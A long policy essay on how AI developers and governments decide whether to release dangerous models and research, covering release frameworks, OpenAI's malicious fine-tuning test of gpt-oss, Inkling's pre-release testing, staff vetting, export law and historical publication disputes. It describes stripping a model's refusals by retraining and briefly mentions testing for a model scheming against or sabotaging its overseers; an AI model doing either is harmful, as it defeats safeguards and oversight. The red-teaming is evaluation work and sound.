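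Meta promises to publish a report with each release that describes the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for the decision. It may redact trade secrets, but says it will explain redactions where it safely can. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* follows this pattern for a closed model and includes sections on the launch decision and the security of the weights. Readers can learn what Meta measured from such a report, but not whether anyone inside the company argued against the launch.

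Google says less about its decisions. According to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026), a DeepMind forum called Launch Review approves model releases, and other reviews cover the applications built on them. Google then watches for misuse through its usage logs, user feedback, social media and trusted partners. The logs help with the hosted Gemini models, but they don't record what people do with Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, on their own computers.

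Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models and offers only hosted access, so its main release decision is whom to admit and when.

The Chinese company Z.AI developed its release criteria with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Tse and colleagues, who describe the criteria, sort models into three zones. A developer can release a "green" model openly if the risk stays acceptable even after someone removes its safeguards. It should release a "yellow" model in stages or only to vetted users, and suspend the release of a "red" one. Tse and colleagues also want stricter limits for open models than for hosted ones, because a capability that a host could manage with monitoring may be too dangerous in a model that anyone can alter.

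The framework asks reviewers to compare the danger with society's capacity to absorb it, for example through better cyber defences or checks on orders of synthetic DNA. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to release openly this year but acceptable next year. This approach is sensible, but it leaves a company that wants to publish considerable room to argue for release, because there is no agreed measure of society's resilience. The framework also leaves each developer to set up its own body to make the decision.

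### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers used to assess the danger of an open model largely by counting how often it refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues point out that this measures the model as released, but a determined attacker would modify it first. They therefore tried, as an attacker would, to make the larger gpt-oss model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method they called malicious fine-tuning.

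OpenAI assumed an attacker with expert knowledge, good training software, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. OpenAI ran this on the same training system it uses for its own reasoning models.

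The researchers began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model did about as well as before on general science questions. For biology, they then trained it to search the web while it worked on specialist questions and looked for errors they had planted in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they gave it a computer terminal and 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. They blocked websites with published solutions and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

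The researchers compared the result with open and closed models. The open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, were all Chinese and represented what an attacker could already download. The closed model was OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below High. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what a clever user might get by tricking the hosted model. This was a meaningful upper limit because OpenAI had just begun to treat a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

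In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest open model, though often by a small margin. It was about level with Kimi K2 on unwritten laboratory know-how, slightly ahead of DeepSeek at finding errors in procedures, and clearly ahead only on a new set of troubleshooting questions. It still fell short of human experts at debugging procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, helped run four more tests, on which the model did about as well as o3 and some 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with web search.

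The cybersecurity training achieved very little. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks that required a longer attack, every model failed every time unless the researchers gave it hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals didn't help, and most of its failures came from general mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker searching a copy of some software for flaws can make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably can't.

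Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to open models' capabilities in biology without significantly advancing them, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

OpenAI's test is more reliable on how much risk gpt-oss adds than on how dangerous it can become. The test may understate the danger because the training sets were small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, the tools were simple, and nobody tried putting back the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out at the start. It probably overstates how much gpt-oss adds to the Chinese models, because the team did not retrain those. Both answers rest on stand-ins for real attacks, some with wide margins of error. The study also left out other dangers, including the model's ability to help improve AI systems, which the team thought was far from High.

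The study also gives developers reason for caution about filtering training data to make open models safe. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biological data for gpt-oss, yet the model did no worse in biology than o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been reduced in this way. Halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing it, and Tse and colleagues cite later studies in which models trained on thoroughly filtered data resisted harmful retraining far better, although a user can still give such a model the missing information in a prompt.

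Tests run before a model's release cannot include tools developed afterward. For example, someone who downloaded gpt-oss in August 2025 can retrain it with methods and data from 2026.

### How developers tested later open releases

Other developers' procedures now also include retraining a model to find its worst case. Meta promises to train a model in the dangerous field whenever it considers opening the weights. Tse and colleagues call such worst-case testing necessary before an open-weight release. They also want auditors to have full access to the weights, and developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change, including a switch from hosted access to open weights.

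Thinking Machines, an American company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, with open weights in July 2026. The company reports in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that it ran its own tests for a wide range of harms and gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous weapons and hacking abilities, and Apollo Research for signs that the model might scheme or sabotage its overseers. The company also trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and ran its weapons and hacking tests on them.

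Neither the testers nor the company found that Inkling would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. That is plausible because Inkling was not among the strongest models of its time. But the retraining, as the company describes it, was less extensive than OpenAI's, since it removed the refusals without also teaching the model biology or hacking. In the gpt-oss study, removing refusals and using web search accounted for most of the gain in biology, so the lighter test should reveal much of the danger, though not all.

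Both companies compared their models with those that others had already released. OpenAI used three Chinese models as its baseline in 2025, and the baseline had risen by the time Thinking Machines made its comparison. A developer that considers only added risk could keep releasing models however high the total risk became. Wallace and colleagues had warned of this cumulative risk and advised developers to consider absolute risk too, which OpenAI did by testing against its High threshold.

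The public record of these tests is uneven. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows new models closely, wrote in *Inkling* that Inkling's model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories and contained almost nothing of interest about the training data. Thinking Machines published its longer explanation of the tests about two weeks after it released the weights. To its credit, it held back the weights of the smaller Inkling-Small until it had finished testing that model.

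### Which staff may reach an unreleased model

Before a release, a company's own employees are the most likely recipients of export-controlled information. The usual safeguard is a technology control plan, which defence contractors and universities have used for decades. BIS looks for six elements in such a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. Just Security recommends that every leading AI company with foreign staff who might gain access to controlled information adopt one.

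An imaginary company in California has three foreign employees. The first, a designer, works on the billing page and never touches an unreleased model. The company checks the designer's immigration status and looks for the name on government watch lists, which is all the vetting most staff would need. The second, a biologist, tests whether an unreleased model would help someone make a weapon. The company would also ask the biologist about regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their officials, and business or financial ties there. The third, an engineer on the training system, could copy the weights or switch off the safeguards. For the few people with that much access, Just Security suggests something close to a government security clearance, with a detailed questionnaire, questions about foreign influence and money troubles, and checks that continue after hiring.

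This scheme sets the level of checks by what an employee could do, and it spares most foreign staff the heavier ones. It is also a better fit than a ban for how companies work. Meta concedes that the strictest limits on access to weights are incompatible with active development, because too many people need to work with the model.

For the biologist, the plan also has to include the log of prompts and responses that Just Security recommends, since the model's answers may be controlled technology. This risk is greatest inside the company, where staff use models that are more capable than the public version and have fewer safeguards. The worst-case test of gpt-oss, for example, was meant to get the most harmful answers possible. The log also discourages misuse and gives the company a record if it has to report a violation to the government.

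A log of a model's answers records a release only after it has happened, and someone who understands both biology and export law has to recognise it. The company also has to guard the log, because it becomes a collection of the most dangerous answers the model has given. Many alarming answers would not be subject to export controls, because they only repeat published papers.

Some roles will still need a licence, and if the biologist is Chinese, the exceptions for partner countries will not help. The applicant has to describe the technology, but nobody knows in advance what a model will output. It might even produce technical data about weapons, which the State Department would normally refuse to license for sharing with a Chinese national. Just Security concludes that companies may have to exclude some employees from tests designed to draw out weapons information, while letting them use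 the model for other work.

Employment law also limits vetting. Most leading American developers are based in California, where an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a person must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written consent and let the person request a copy of the report. A specialist in economic espionage told a Senate committee that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a company should not show a candidate a counterintelligence assessment. Other states have their own privacy rules, and federal law restricts discrimination based on national origin.

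The federal government could do the sensitive part of the vetting itself. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their models, including by vetting personnel. Officials could then keep the secret information and give the company only a recommendation. Just Security also suggests that Congress override California's procedure for a few defined roles. Either change would make vetting easier, but the person vetted might lose a job over a mistake in a file they cannot see. The right to a copy of the report is meant to let people catch such mistakes.

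Outsiders see almost nothing of these decisions. Meta's reports outline how it protects its weights, but outsiders cannot check how many people have access to them. Anthropic's foreign staff lost access to two models in June 2026, and the public learned of this only because a government order had shut those models off for everyone.

### Where universities and companies differ

The same kind of review works differently in the two settings, because the reviewers have different reasons to say yes or no.

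| | University | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive to publish | Strong, since careers depend on papers | Mixed: papers help to recruit staff but also inform competitors, while open weights can win users |
| Ownership of results | Researchers usually control their papers; the university or a sponsor may own patents and data | The company owns its employees' work, and managers decide |
| Fundamental research exclusion | BIS presumes that it applies | The company must show that it intends to publish and leaves its researchers free to do so |
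| Share of staff with access to weights | Often the whole project team, students included | Many may use an unreleased model; few should be able to copy it |
| Security capacity | Small central offices, with computers spread over many laboratories | Specialist security teams, guarding a more valuable target |
| Outside scrutiny | Peer review, funders and government audits | The company's own reports and the testers it chooses; anyone can examine a model after an open release |
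| Cost of a wrong "no" | A lost paper or a delayed thesis, and knowledge that nobody uses | Lost users or reputation, though the company can still use a withheld method itself |

The last row explains much of the difference in how universities and companies treat papers. If a university stops a harmless paper, the researchers may have nothing else to show for two years' work. A company that stops one still benefits from the method, and its researchers bear most of the loss. Berkowitz describes frustration at DeepMind and a concern that being unable to publish can harm researchers. These incentives would probably lead universities to approve some papers they should have stopped, and companies to hold back many that were safe to publish.

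Companies are better equipped than universities to keep a secret, though they may not be better at deciding what should be secret. A company can pay for continuous monitoring and restrict a file to a dozen people. Few universities could do this with a model trained by a changing group of doctoral students.

### Whether commercial secrecy makes control unnecessary

If companies already withhold their most valuable work, the government might gain little by ordering them to. DeepMind's embargo delays some papers for as long as a slow licensing office might, and it covers work that is on no control list. A company needs no inspectors to make it keep its work secret, because a leak would cost it money. Meta also withheld its stronger model when it released its first open model of 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gave the open model 35 points on an index that combines several benchmarks,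 and gave Muse Spark 1.2, the closed flagship, 57.

But within a week, Meta reversed its decision to keep the flagship closed. It launched Muse Spark 1.2 on 5 August 2026 without mentioning open weights. On 10 August, when it released Muse Glimmer, it promised to open the flagship too within weeks. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* interprets the reversal as a response to events, made after Meta had concluded that wide distribution was worth more to it than control. In the spring, commentators had expected Meta to move towards closed models.

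Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended open release by arguing that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models are needed to challenge those of DeepSeek and Moonshot. He may well believe this, but the dangers of Muse Spark 1.2 are unlikely to have changed in five days. Meta's own rules call for additional tests before an open release, and for an updated report when a closed model becomes open. Either Meta had done the extra tests before a launch that did not require them, or it announced the open release before it had the results.

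For other companies, openness is part of the business. Thinking Machines concentrates on customisation rather than trying to beat OpenAI or Anthropic on benchmarks, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It offers its open-weight model, Inkling, on Tinker, its service for fine-tuning models, so the free weights can attract customers. In the last phase of Inkling's training, the company used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Opening a model can therefore help other developers build their own.

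To show how a company's interest differs from the public's, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* compares a private laboratory with a planner who counts all the harms and benefits of a release policy. The laboratory chooses the policy that maximizes π − χJ, where π is its profit, J is the harm to everyone and χ is the share of that harm it bears.

Suppose that releasing a model's weights, instead of hosting the model, would raise a company's profit by $20 million and cause $100 million of additional harm. The company would bear a tenth of that harm through lawsuits and damage to its reputation, so it would gain $10 million overall and release the weights. The release is worthwhile for society only if its total benefits, including the company's profit, exceed $100 million, but the company doesn't need to find out whether they do.

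The formula also predicts the opposite mistake. If opening a harmless model would cost the company $5 million in subscriptions but bring hospitals and researchers $50 million in benefits, the company will keep it closed to protect its revenue, even though a security reviewer would have no reason to stop the release.

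## Earlier attempts to review or license scientific publication

Authors and companies largely decide what to release, and both can have reasons to publish work that may harm others. Governments have tried to intervene in these decisions for half a century. In cryptography and biology, American officials mostly asked researchers to submit to review, or made review a condition of funding. A few times, a government forbade publication without its permission and had to defend the restriction in court.

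### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

In the mid-1970s, university researchers began developing powerful new encryption methods. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign governments' communications and protects American ones. The agency was working on equipment that would stay in use until 2030, and open research might expose weaknesses in it or prompt other governments to improve their own codes.

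*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes how an NSA employee, writing from his home address in 1977, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that papers at its next symposium might break arms-export law. The symposium went ahead, but faculty advisers presented some students' papers so that the presenters would have their universities' legal backing. The NSA's director denied trying to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that the employee had acted on his own.

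The following year the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, to keep secret an encryption device he had invented. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed how it worked. The office gave no reason, end date or route of appeal, and rescinded the order after protests.

The American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 to find a more acceptable arrangement. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered requiring authors to submit every cryptography paper to the NSA but decided against it, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the agency needed. In 1981 they proposed a voluntary scheme instead, partly because they expected researchers to cooperate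 with it more readily.

Under the scheme, the NSA consulted the technical societies and then chose the topics it wanted to see. Authors could send a manuscript to the agency and to a journal at the same time. The agency would promptly return the paper with any changes, deletions or delay it wanted, and explain its requests as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Neither the author nor the journal had to accept the result.

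By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found a security problem in two. It settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction, according to Wallerstein. Participation was high for a field that published fewer than 100 papers a year, but it is impossible to tell from the count whether researchers submitted the most sensitive papers.

Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and that a voluntary scheme could be a first step towards a compulsory one. The NSA worried instead that a "blockbuster" result might be published before it could react, because journals reviewed papers at the same time as the agency did. It thought this would become more likely as private companies brought more people into the field.

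The scheme was voluntary, but it was also not entirely separate from government funding. The NSA already read cryptography proposals sent to the National Science Foundation, and in 1980 it objected to two, one by Leonard Adleman and one by Ronald Rivest. The foundation funded Adleman but required him to hold back, for up to 60 days, any results that might need classification while officials reviewed them. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Rivest worked, objected to this wording and negotiated different terms for his grant. It already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to colleagues for comment.

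The causes of the scheme's decline are clearer than its timing. The scheme had suited a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and an agency that used cryptography and could understand their papers. As the field grew and companies entered it, the NSA had less influence over who took part. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on fast encryption in software. Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed, but a reviewer gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it to an internet discussion group. By then much of the dispute concerned encryption software, which the scheme was not designed to review. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists NSA review of material for open meetings among the practices that had caused conflict with academic cryptographers.

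Machine learning has far too many authors for the NSA's scheme to work across the field. The scheme would better suit the companies that train the largest models, since they are few enough for a technically competent agency to get to know them all. They could show the agency a model before releasing it, much as cryptographers sent in manuscripts. But a company can ignore advice it dislikes, and the Xerox case suggests that compliance may depend on how much the company needs the government's business.

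### The dispute over the H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads from person to person. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory systems resemble ours. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had obtained similar results. The US government had funded both projects. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

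Earlier reviews had not prevented the dispute. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity specialist, said in The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* that nobody had accused Fouchier of breaking a laboratory rule. Fouchier had sat on the advisory board for the Dutch biosecurity code of conduct and had used the code when he started the project, but his team was surprised by its success. A newly trained AI model can surprise its developer in the same way.

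The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts with no power to stop publication, for advice. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals leave out methodological details that could help someone recreate the virus. Scientists and health officials who needed the details would get them through a secure system. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* notes that a 60-day moratorium on research with such viruses followed in January.

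The secure system never came about. GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains that when the researchers reluctantly agreed to limited distribution, their work lost the American export-control exemption for fundamental research. Dutch export controls also applied. When the NSABB met again in March 2012, the US and Dutch governments had to issue special licences before its international experts could read the revised papers. The experts received paper copies and had to return them.

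Officials told the NSABB that legal and security obstacles made it impossible to share the details with some people and not others, so the board could recommend only full publication or none. It chose full publication. The researchers had also supplied new information and clarifications, so the board reversed its position partly because it had reassessed the risk. A World Health Organization meeting had recommended full publication in February because the results would help countries watch for dangerous mutations. Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, reports that a third of the board's members still opposed publishing Fouchier's findings. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May, and Fouchier's in June after a separate dispute with the Dutch government.

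Members who feared misuse had some historical evidence. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, recounts that al-Qaeda's deputy leader started an anthrax programme after studying Western biomedical publications. The group built a crude laboratory and began to grow the bacterium but never carried out an attack, which shows that reading the publications was not enough.

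Enemark thinks that governments should be able to authorise sharing with selected recipients when they are unsure whether publication would do more good than harm. The NSABB lacked this option, which would have done some harm to the careers of scientists who need publications. Hosted access already partly provides it for AI models, because people can use a model without receiving its weights, whereas a virologist cannot let a colleague use a method without explaining it.

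### What the July 2026 biology rules require

The H5N1 dispute led to a series of US policies on dangerous biology, the last of which dated from 2024. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced them that July. The older rules mostly depended on lists of pathogens, while the new policy starts from what an experiment could do. It defines "dangerous gain-of-function" research as work that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes. These include making a biological agent spread more easily, defeating a vaccine and recreating an extinct virus. Federal agencies may not fund such work. They may fund research that has only the potential to produce one of these outcomes, once a review has confirmed that it falls outside the ban.

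Before applying for federal money, the lead researcher must decide whether the proposed work meets either definition and attest to the answer in writing. The institution must confirm that it has evaluated the proposal and that the attestation is correct. If the work might be dangerous, a committee of at least five life-science experts at the institution, none with a conflict of interest, helps the researcher weigh its risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding the project, the committee and the researcher also write a plan to reduce the risk, and a single federal review body examines the case, normally within 90 days. The review body makes a recommendation to the agency, which decides whether to fund the project.

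The process still begins with self-review, because a project reaches the federal body only if the researcher, the institution or the agency recognises the danger. But the federal body may now audit a random sample of up to a quarter of each year's "no" attestations. A researcher or institution that deliberately answers falsely can lose its federal funding and be barred from more for up to five years. If the work turns out to be dangerous after the award, the researcher must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours.

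The policy does not require researchers to clear manuscripts with the government. If a journal asks authors to identify covered research, they must describe the precautions they took and the status of their institution's review. Journals "could consider" stricter review. However, a risk plan, which becomes a condition of the grant, may require researchers to notify a publisher before they submit a paper, or limit how they share information. Institutions must also avoid releasing information that would compromise national security. The policy therefore covers publication case by case, mainly through promises that researchers make before they have results.

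A plan that restricts publication could also make the deemed-export rule apply to a project's foreign staff. After the H5N1 dispute, Orr, a biologist at BIS, wrote *How not to “run afowl” of deemed export regulations*. She advised laboratories to check, before a project starts, for signs that the research might not be fully published, and to check again as projects and staff change. The 2026 policy leaves export law unchanged, so an institution has to apply both sets of rules.

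The policy is more lenient toward computer models than experiments. It applies if a team plans to make a biological agent that it designed by computer, but it does not prohibit purely computational work, even designing new agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern is involved. A university could therefore train a virus-designing model with federal money and publish its weights without review under this policy. The White House has not set up a separate approval process for such models, but its science office is to convene a group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet.

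An institution that receives any federal life-science funding must also evaluate its privately funded research and report potentially dangerous projects once a year, so these duties will usually cover all of a university's biology research. A company that does life-science research without federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures.

Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that research the National Institutes of Health had paused in 2025 would stay suspended until agencies issued guidance and the review system was ready. The attestations therefore had no track record yet. The RAND working paper proposes a different check, on information rather than experiments. Researchers would assess the hazard before a project, by its midpoint, and at the end, when an independent reviewer could compare the answers. The last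 assessment could catch a surprise like Fouchier's before the paper is published.

### How much research such reviews could reach

According to the RAND working paper, the NSABB acknowledged that earlier US policies on dangerous biology covered only a small fraction of the relevant research. It urged the government to review a wider range of work and issue clearer guidance faster.

Software can widen review by reading papers as they appear. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* on bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before peer review. They collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers from 2024 and 2025. A keyword filter, built from US policy terms and an international list of controlled biological items, kept 2,361 of them. The team then gave the 1,000 most recent of these to the language model GPT-4.1.

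The model scored each abstract from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the work might make a pathogen more harmful or help it infect new hosts. The team ran the scoring three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and flagged any paper that averaged at least 3 on any criterion. Of the 232 flagged papers, 114 met a criterion for dual-use research of concern, 142 met one for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, and 53 met one of the team's own criteria for sensitive technical detail, with some papers in more than one group.

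The 232 flagged papers are 23 per cent of those the model scored. If the other 1,361 papers that passed the filter had been flagged at the same rate, the total would have been about 548, or 1 per cent of the papers collected. A small team of specialists could read that many in two years, but the estimate assumes that the most recent papers resemble the older ones.

The scores were not very reliable. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By convention, 0.8 is good enough for firm conclusions and 0.67 for exploratory ones. GPT-4.1 reached 0.67 on eight of the 17 criteria and 0.8 on none. Scores that were consistent across runs could still be wrong. A second model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, gave the filtered papers an average score of 0.19, against 1.16 from GPT-4.1.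 The preprint also uses different names for some criteria in different places, which makes the results for individual categories hard to interpret.

As a check, the team scored 500 bioRxiv papers that the filter had rejected and 500 papers from a site that mainly hosts physics, mathematics and computer science. Both groups scored close to zero. This suggests that the system can tell relevant biology from other work, but no large group of human experts checked whether the flagged papers were dangerous. The system also read only abstracts, while the details needed to repeat an experiment are usually in the methods, supplements and code.

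Such a tool could help a university or website decide which papers a specialist should read. It would be harder to use for AI models. Biologists have long lists of pathogens and techniques to search for, but the description of a general-purpose model may give no sign of dangerous abilities that can be found only by running it.

### The injunction against *The Progressive*

The US government has rarely asked a court to stop the publication of technical information. Its best-known attempt began in March 1979, when it sued *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, over an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, the journalist who wrote it, had no security clearance and worked from public sources and interviews. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information on nuclear weapon design even if a private citizen works it out, and allows courts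 to forbid its disclosure.

In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction that barred publication of the article while the case continued. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, because only a state has the resources to build a hydrogen bomb, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. Orders that stop speech before it is published, known as prior restraints, are very hard to justify under the First Amendment, but Warren found that the likely harm was grave, direct, immediate and irreparable enough to justify this one.

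The magazine argued that the information was already public. In May a researcher found government reports with closely related information on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, but Warren kept the injunction in place. The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court ruled, a Madison newspaper printed a letter by the computer programmer Charles Hansen that described much of the same design. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine published the article that autumn.

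No higher court decided whether the injunction was constitutional, or whether Congress could make information secret from the moment someone thinks of it. A district judge's decision does not bind other courts, but this one shows that a judge may block publication of a technical article if the feared harm is severe enough.

Supporters of control could argue that this reasoning is stronger for the weights of a dangerous model. Morland's readers would have needed a weapons programme to use what they learned, whereas someone with the weights needs only computers to run them. Publication is irreversible in both cases. But the government had a statute that singled out nuclear weapons information and authorised injunctions, and it has no equivalent statute for AI models. It would also have to show direct and immediate harm from a file that most people would use to write code or summarise documents.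 The injunction became pointless once a similar account appeared elsewhere. This would happen sooner with models if foreign open-weight developers published comparable ones.

### Encryption code as speech

The dispute over encryption reached the courts because the government treated encryption software as an item that needed an export licence. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish its source code and a paper about it, and to discuss both at academic meetings. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. The Commerce Department took over control of civilian encryption at the end of 1996, and the case continued against its rules.

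In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, so requiring a licence before publication was a prior restraint on scientific expression. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and did not let applicants challenge a refusal in court. The dissenting judge thought that source code was mainly a tool for controlling a computer, and that its use for exchanging ideas was incidental.

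The majority expressed no opinion on whether object code is speech, because Bernstein's case did not involve any. The court later agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the ruling. In January 2000 the government relaxed its rules to let people post most encryption source code online if they notified officials. A district court dismissed what remained of the case in 2003. The government had changed the restriction before the courts settled whether it was legal, much as it later lifted the Anthropic requirement while the Legion LegalTech suit was pending.

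Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case because he wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department let him export a printed book chapter containing source code, but required a licence for the same code in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can.

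The same court said judges must also consider what code does when it runs. Its test allows a restriction that serves an important government interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts speech no more than necessary. The government would have to show that the danger it cited was real. Because the export rules had just changed, the court sent the case back without deciding whether they met this test. *Junger* is therefore a clearer precedent than *Bernstein* on whether source code is speech, but it gives little guidance on which export controls are lawful.

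### Whether model weights are speech

Neither case concerned anything quite like model weights. Unlike source code, which a programmer chooses line by line and can explain to a colleague, weights are not chosen individually, and even specialists learn what a model does mainly by running it. Critics of constitutional protection can therefore argue that publishing weights is closer to distributing a machine than to publishing an article. The musical score would be a poor comparison for weights, since musicians can read a score without playing it.

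The best argument that model weights are speech is that communication does not always require the recipient to read the object directly. Researchers publish weights so that others can test their claims, look for bias and study how the model represents ideas. A paper's claim that a model is safe is more credible if critics can examine the model. The weights also convey the developer's choices about the model's data, training and behaviour. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court said that creating and disseminating information counts as speech, without limiting this to information that people can easily read.

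Opponents can reply that this would protect almost any digital file. Stolen passwords and machine-tool instructions are information too, yet governments regulate what people do with them. The comparison with object code is harder for developers, because the *Bernstein* majority did not rule on object code and based its reasoning on how cryptographers read and write source code. If a court treated weights like object code, the developer would have to prove their expressive use from scratch. That would probably be easier for a small research model released with its data and code than for a commercial model whose maker explains little about it.

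A control on model weights could survive even if weights are protected speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York accepted that computer code was speech, but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs because the order was aimed at what the program did. A government could defend a control on weights in the same way, but it would need evidence that the covered models were dangerous. A control on every model above some computing limit might restrict far more than necessary. The January 2025 export-control entry for weights would have avoided much of this argument because it did not cover published weights.

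Developers would have a stronger case against a licensing system with no deadlines or appeal. The *Bernstein* majority objected to the lack of both because officials could suppress work they disliked without explaining why. An AI company could make the same objection to a licence requirement imposed by letter and covering everything its model might produce. But a court would consider these objections under the First Amendment only if it accepted that the rule restricted expression.

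A release often includes a paper, source code and weights, and judges could treat the three differently. The paper has the strongest protection because people read it to learn ideas. Source code has considerable protection under *Junger*, depending on what the code does. Protection for weights is the least certain. A government could therefore find it easier to stop the release of a model than the publication of its training method. This would suit a company that already keeps its methods secret, but it would matter more to a university group that wants others to reproduce its results.

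### The Dutch export licence

After the NSABB changed its advice, Fouchier still could not send his revised paper to *Science*. Some Dutch officials wanted to block it but had no law that let them censor research. According to slides published by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office, the officials thought an export licence was the only instrument they had. European Union regulations covered highly pathogenic bird flu viruses and related technology, and emailing the paper to an American journal would send that technology out of the Union.

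Fouchier needed an export licence before he submitted the paper, and he risked up to six years in prison if he went ahead without one. He told National Public Radio by email, in a report carried by GBH, that the journal would have a First Amendment right to publish once he formally submitted the paper, and that the Dutch government wanted to use export control to prevent this. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence on 27 April 2012. The responsible minister told the Dutch lower house, in a letter printed in its *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), that he had taken into account the favourable advice of the NSABB, an American panel whose recommendations were not binding.

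Erasmus Medical Center sued to establish that no licence had been needed. It argued that the regulations exempted basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. Fouchier said he was trying to understand how the virus spreads between mammals and that his methods were well known.

In September 2013 the district court ruled for the government. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013) reports that the court held that making the virus airborne was "a practical goal" and so went beyond basic research. The court also held that judges should interpret the exemptions strictly to preserve the rules against weapons proliferation, and that scientists have no right to decide for themselves whether their work is basic research.

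In the summer of 2015 the appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that judgment. Because Erasmus had received the licence it applied for, the court held that there was no case to bring and that the lower court should not have ruled. It did not decide whether Fouchier's work was basic research or whether the government could demand a licence for a manuscript. Van der Bruggen thought that another researcher could raise these points by refusing to apply for a licence, or by suing if denied one. Refusing to apply would risk prison, and suing would delay publication.

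The government considered its approach vindicated and later told the Tweede Kamer that researchers must check before publishing whether they need a licence. Van der Bruggen pointed out that neither court had dealt with publication in a Dutch journal, which might not formally be an export but would make the findings available online worldwide. Conference talks raise the same difficulty, and Fouchier had already announced his first results at a conference in Malta.

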